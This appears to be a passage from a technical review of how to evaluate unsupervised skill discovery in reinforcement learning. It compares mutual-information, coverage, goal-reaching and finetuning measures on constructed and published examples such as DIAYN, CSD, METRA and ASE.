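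### A guarantee for choosing among skills

Ji and colleagues prove a result that is closer to zero-shot use. The agent sees a new reward function, picks the skill that earns the most under it, and does no further training. J is the average reward it earns this way, over many randomly drawn reward functions. Their Theorem 4.3 states that

J ≥ I(S;Z) / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

With mutual information in natural-log units, J is therefore at least about half of I(S;Z). Ji and colleagues present this as a result about potential empowerment, but the inequality holds for any skill set, so it also applies to the effective empowerment of the skills an agent has learned.

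The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each with a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. If all states have equal weight, the variance of each reward equals the number of states, and no state is more likely than another to matter. Under these conditions, skills with high mutual information cannot be useless on average, because at least one of them will usually suit the reward.

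The guarantee can be far below the true value. With 16 places and a skill that reliably reaches each one, the theorem guarantees an average of 1.4, while the actual average is about 7.1. Usefulness can therefore fall a lot as mutual information rises without violating the guarantee.

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting points. From X, two skills each reach their own place with certainty. From Y, three skills each reach their own place with probability 23/30 and otherwise land in one of the other two. The table gives J for both, and for a version of Y with slightly more reliable skills:

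| Starting point | Mutual information | J with the paper's reward variances | J with a variance of 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: two certain skills | 1.00 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Y: three skills, 77% reliable | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Y with 80% reliable skills | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

An agent that seeks high empowerment would choose X, although Y offers better average rewards in the paper's version. This mismatch depends partly on the scaling, which gives rewards a variance of 2 in X and 3 in Y. With equal variances, X offers slightly better average rewards. If the reliability of Y's skills is raised to 80%, Y offers better average rewards under both scalings, but the agent would still choose X. More mutual information can therefore mean less useful skills, even with finite states and evenly distributed rewards.

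### Where the guarantee disappears

In continuous spaces, an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills that all do nearly the same thing. Proposition G.2 in Ji and colleagues' paper describes K skills, each of which reaches a different point inside a ball of radius ε. Their mutual information, measured at a random future time, is γ log K, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how far ahead that time tends to be. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

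For example, 1,024 skills might each move a robot to a different point within a centimetre of the same spot. With γ = 0.99, they have 9.9 bits of mutual information. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, choosing the best skill instead of the worst gains at most 0.02.

The proposition assumes that the robot can reach each point exactly and that the reward changes smoothly. If the task is to press a small button, a centimetre could matter a great deal. The result also depends on how the evaluator measures distance. Two poses with very different joint angles are far apart in the full state space, even if the robot's body stays in the same place. The proposition therefore does not cover every set of static skills.

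Uneven reward distributions explain those cases better. In Appendix H, Ji and colleagues drop the assumption that rewards vary equally in every direction, where a direction is a pattern of rewards across the states. The guarantee then shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance in any direction. If that variance is 0.01 instead of the even distribution's 1, a tenth of the guarantee remains, and if it is zero, none does. In Proposition H.2, they construct skills with arbitrarily high mutual information for which J is zero.

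For example, four skills that hold different poses in room A can have nearly 2 bits of mutual information. If tasks differ only in the reward they give for being in room A or room B, all four skills earn the same reward as each other on any given task, so being able to choose between them has no benefit.

This case needs only a finite number of states, but it assumes that posture never affects the reward and that the agent must use its skills as they are. Poses could help if some tasks reward standing, or if finetuning can turn an upright pose into a walk, as DIAYN's scores on Quadruped suggest. A measured collapse in usefulness therefore depends on the tasks as well as the skills. An evaluator should choose the tasks before training begins, because changing them between checkpoints could lower measured usefulness even if the skills had not changed.

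### Objectives that empower a person

Evidence about an agent's own skills applies only partly to systems trained to empower someone else. Ji and colleagues cite three papers on using empowerment or its variants for assistance: *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2026) and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The mathematical warnings apply to any assistant trained to increase the mutual information between a person's choices and their outcomes. Such an assistant could give someone many distinguishable options that are nearly identical, or that affect nothing the person cares about. The experiments on posing robots apply less well, because those robots chose the behaviour that made their own codes recognisable, whereas a person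 chooses actions for their own reasons. A test for overoptimization would have to track both the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment and whether the person achieves their goals. It should also track the effects on other people, since increasing one person's control can reduce someone else's.

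## Comparing what each measure catches and misses

Every measure so far gives a good score to some kind of collapsed skill set. To make these failures easier to compare, this section applies the same tests to five skill sets in one hypothetical example. No agents were trained, and the scores follow from the assumptions below.

### Five constructed skill sets

An agent with 16 equally likely skill codes starts on an open plane, in the centre of a 1-by-1 bin. A single object lies 5 units to the east, and the agent can move it only by gripping it. Each run lasts 200 steps, long enough to travel 20 units.

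- **Posers** (static skills) stay at the start and hold 16 different poses.
- **Copies** (duplicate skills) run 20 units west under every code.
- **Wanderers** (inconsistent skills) run 20 units in a straight line, but each run picks a new direction at random, whatever the code.
- **Runners** go 20 units in 16 evenly spaced directions. Their paths pass on either side of the object.
- **Carriers** walk to the object, grip it and carry it 15 units in one of 16 evenly spaced directions.

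The evaluator runs each code three times, which gives 48 runs, and then applies five measures:

- **Information:** a well-calibrated new classifier guesses the code from the full final state.
- **Policy coverage:** counted in 1-by-1 bins over the 48 runs.
- **Position goals:** each goal lies 10 units from the start in a random direction. The evaluator finds the code whose saved runs came closest and runs it once more. The new run succeeds if the agent passes within 3 units of the goal.
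- **Object goals:** the same test for the object, with goals 10 units from where it lies.
- **Finetuning:** the task pays one point per unit travelled west. The evaluator picks the best-scoring code, as URLB does, and finetunes from there.

The table gives the chosen code's average score before finetuning. The last column is a judgement based on the assumption that an agent that can already run learns this task faster than one that cannot.

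| Skill set | Information | Coverage | Position goals | Object goals | Score before finetuning | Expected finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posers | 4 bits | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | Slow |
| Copies | 0 bits | 21 | 10% | 0% | 20 | Fastest |
| Wanderers | 0 bits | About 690 | 10% | 0% | 0 | Fairly fast |
| Runners | 4 bits | 389 | 100% | 0% | 19.6 | Fast |
| Carriers | 4 bits | 279 | 100% | 100% | 9.7 | Fairly fast |

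The wanderers have by far the highest coverage, although their codes don't affect what they do. A runner follows the same line each time it repeats a code, so 48 runs produce only 16 lines, while the wanderers' 48 runs produce 48 different ones. The carriers rank third on coverage, even though only they can do anything with the object.

The wanderers score 10% on position goals because the evaluator requires an extra run, which sets off in a new direction and usually misses. If the evaluator took the best of the 48 saved runs instead, at least one would pass close enough to about 99% of the goals.

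The runners score perfectly on position goals only because passing near a goal counts as a success. They end 20 units from the start and at least 10 from any goal, so they would score 0% if success depended on final distance. A runner also spends at most 30% of its run within 3 units of the goal, so it would score poorly on the time-at-goal measure that Zheng and colleagues used.

The copies do best on the finetuning task because it happens to reward the only behavior they can perform. If the task rewarded running east instead, their starting score would be −20.

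### A real case of skills that ignore the object

A similar case to the runners occurs in robot manipulation. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained skills in three Fetch environments, where a robot arm can move an object on a table. They measured coverage by counting the 0.1-by-0.1 bins that the object entered. DIAYN, DADS and LSD varied the arm's position and joint angles but mostly left the object alone.

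Their own method, CSD, gives more credit for changes that the current skills rarely produce. A model predicts the mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s) of the next state, and the distance between consecutive states is

d(s, s') = (s' − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s' − μ(s))

If the gripper's position typically varies by 0.1 around its predicted value and the object's by 0.01, a deviation of 0.1 from the prediction counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object. As the agent learns to move the object, the object's predicted variance grows and the credit shrinks, which pushes the agent towards something harder. In the Kitchen environment, CSD first learned to slide a cabinet door, and the credit for that fell as it moved on to other objects.

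CSD moved the object in all three Fetch environments. In a version of Kitchen with 13 tasks and 16 skill codes, it completed 10 tasks on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and 0 for DADS. DIAYN beat LSD here, even though LSD's skills move the robot around on Ant, while DIAYN's only change its pose. A task counted as complete if any of 50 runs succeeded, so luck could have raised the scores. But a controller trained on top of CSD's frozen skills also did much better than controllers using the other methods' skills, which is stronger evidence of control.

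An object test covers only the objects the evaluator thinks to include. *SUSD* reports that skills from distance-based methods still don't engage everything the agent could control. *SkiLD* points out that no skill set can cover every possible state of a household with many objects, and that encouraging varied states there often produces simple skills poorly suited to tasks. In such environments, the evaluator should report a separate result for each object, because an average could hide objects the agent never touches.

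### The smallest set of measures that separates all five

The five coverage scores are all different, but someone who saw only "279" could not tell whether it came from carriers, runners on shorter runs or a few wanderers. It is safer to ask whether each score is high or low. Two yes-or-no results have only four combinations, so separating five skill sets takes at least three measures. Information, coverage and object goals are enough:

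| Skill set | More than 2 bits? | More than 100 bins? | Reaches most object goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posers | Yes | No | No |
| Copies | No | No | No |
| Wanderers | No | Yes | No |
| Runners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carriers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The share of position goals reached cannot replace coverage, because it is 10% for both the copies and the wanderers. The score before finetuning could replace coverage in this example, but only because the task matches the copies' direction. If the task rewarded running east, the copies and the wanderers would both fail.

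Counting the bins that the object enters can substitute for object goals, and it needs no new runs. The count is 277 for the carriers and 1 for every other set. But object goals are the better final test, because the count has the same weakness as coverage. An agent that carried the object in a random direction each time would also score well.

Position goals add nothing here because the evaluator tries every code. In practice, they are still needed to check whether the selection rule can find the right code.

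### From the cheapest test to the most expensive

With 16 codes, 20 runs of 200 steps per code come to 64,000 steps for each seed, or 640,000 for ten seeds. Finetuning on URLB takes 12 tasks × 10 seeds × 100,000 steps = 12 million steps for each method, at a single checkpoint. It makes sense to get as much as possible from the saved runs first:

1. **Fix the test conditions.** Turn off early termination, train and run the control agents, and save the runs of every code.
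2. **Measure movement and consistency.** From the saved runs, calculate how far each code moves the agent and each object, how many bins they enter, and how much repeated runs of the same code differ. This requires no training. Use the same number of runs per code for every method.
3. **Train a new classifier on the saved runs.** It needs no more time in the simulator.
4. **Test position and object goals.** Try every code first, then the selection rule. Fifty goals with one new run each add 10,000 steps per seed.
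5. **Train a controller on the frozen skills.** Each task needs its own training run.
6. **Finetune the networks.** Also record the scores of random and selected skills before finetuning starts.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether the skills have collapsed can often skip the transfer tests. If the agent never leaves its starting bin and no object moves, the skills are static, and adding a controller will not change that diagnosis. Finetuning could even hide the problem, as it did for DIAYN's static skills on Quadruped.

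### When training has already used the measure

As with METRA and x-y coverage, a high score is weaker evidence if the agent trained on an objective close to the measure. A low score is still informative, because it shows that training failed to achieve even its own objective.

If a designer rewarded the constructed agent for coverage alone, the wanderers would earn about 690 and the carriers 279, so training would favour the less useful behaviour. Adding a reward for information would rule out the wanderers, but the runners would still beat the carriers.

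*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* describes a similar problem with METRA when the state includes a humanoid's global position. Joint angles and other local measurements stay within limits, but global position does not, so the agent can keep earning reward just by moving away, and its skills become different directions of travel. Such an agent could pass every test that the runners pass.

The same paper tested whether humanoids could reach a goal in a commanded style, such as walking backwards. Part of the reward depended on choosing a skill code close to the code for that style, but not directly on how the body moved. CALM, one of the methods tested, learns skills by imitating recorded human motion. It reached the goals but ran forwards instead of moving in the commanded style. Comparing its movements with the recorded style revealed this failure, which the success rate could not show.

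An evaluator should keep at least one measure out of both training and the choice of settings, so that it stays independent. CSD, for example, trains with a distance that rewards moving hard-to-move objects, so the number of bins an object enters is not a fully independent measure of its skills. Asking the robot to put the object down at a chosen spot would be a better test.

### When only a few codes collapse

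Now suppose that 13 of the runners' 16 codes still work, but three codes from different parts of the circle make the agent stand in three distinct poses. The overall scores barely show it:

- Information stays at 4 bits, because each pose identifies its code.
- Coverage falls from 389 bins to about 320, a drop that could pass for ordinary variation between seeds.
- Success on position goals falls only from 100% to 92%, because the neighbouring skills reach most of the same goals.

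If the three codes instead copied one of the working runners, information would fall to 3.5 bits, still 88% of the maximum.

A table with one row per code makes the problem obvious. Each row should give the distance travelled, the spread between repeated runs, the distance to the most similar other skill, and how far each object moved. In the first case, three codes would have a distance of zero. For continuous codes, the evaluator can tabulate a random sample, and should show the whole distribution along with the worst cases.

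*ComSD* (2023) collects 1,000 states from each of eleven Walker skills and measures how active each skill is by the average distance from a state to its nearest neighbours. It then reports the maximum, range and variance across skills. The range and variance were much larger for ComSD's skills than for those of other methods, which *ComSD* takes as a sign that its skills include both movement and static postures. Static postures can be useful because some tasks require standing still. But three broken codes among 13 good ones would also increase the range and variance, so these summaries cannot distinguish deliberate variety from a partial collapse. Reporting each skill's value and showing videos of the least active skills would help to tell them apart.

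In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) found a partial collapse that an average had hidden. They compared CALM with ASE, an earlier method that combines a DIAYN-style objective with a reward for resembling recorded human motion. For each method, they drew 100,000 random pairs of codes and measured the distance between the resulting trajectories. The average distance was 3.91 for ASE and 3.36 for CALM, so ASE looked more diverse.

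The researchers then ran 10,000 random codes and matched each trajectory to the most similar of 8,902 recorded motions. ASE covered less of the dataset than CALM, and many of its codes produced movements close to the same few motions. They describe this as a form of coverage collapse. The difference between the two averages is small relative to their reported spreads (0.73 and 1.15), so ASE's lead is not strong evidence. The match counts are more useful because they show which behaviours the codes keep repeating.

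### Two humanoid results where the measures disagree

Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained METRA on their humanoid, giving it body measurements instead of camera images. METRA optimized its training objectives well. But in every run and with every setting they tried, the humanoid fell over, lay still in different positions and reached none of the goal poses.

METRA was supposed to prevent this kind of static skill. The researchers suggest that its earlier success with a humanoid depended on the coloured floor and two-dimensional codes, which both favoured travel. To test this, they gave METRA's embedding only the velocity of the robot's pelvis as input. The robot then moved in different directions under different skills. This is good evidence that the embedding's input matters a great deal, and that a distance-based objective does not rule out static skills by itself.

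This result is weaker evidence about METRA in its original form, because the researchers used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, changed the skill code every 150 steps, and started about a fifth of training episodes from random falling positions. Any of these changes could have made lying down more likely.

They also replaced the DIAYN part of ASE with METRA and compared the two versions:

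| Measure | METRA alone | ASE with METRA | ASE with DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task reward, out of 300 | 6.4 | 38.0 | 105.7 |
| Goal poses reached | 0% | 24% | 22% |
| New motions followed successfully | 0% | 56% | 40% |
| Average distance from new motions (lower is better) | 9.95 | 2.12 | 1.99 |

The DIAYN version earns almost three times as much task reward as the METRA version, but the METRA version is clearly better at following motions. The goal results are too uncertain to settle which is better overall, because the DIAYN version's 22% has a reported spread of 37 percentage points.

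Some of the gap in task reward probably comes from the rule for choosing a code for each task, which fitted the task reward to changes in METRA's embedding. The researchers did not expect this rule to work well, because the sum of those changes depends mainly on where a run ends, while the tasks give reward at every step. Trying many codes on each task would show whether the METRA version had better skills that the rule did not select.

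The last two rows disagree even though both measure how well the robot copies a motion. A run succeeds only if it stays within 0.5 of the recorded motion at every step. Small timing errors have little effect on the average distance, but a few very poor runs can raise it a lot. The METRA version may therefore follow more motions from start to finish but stray further from the rest. Results for each motion would show whether this happened.
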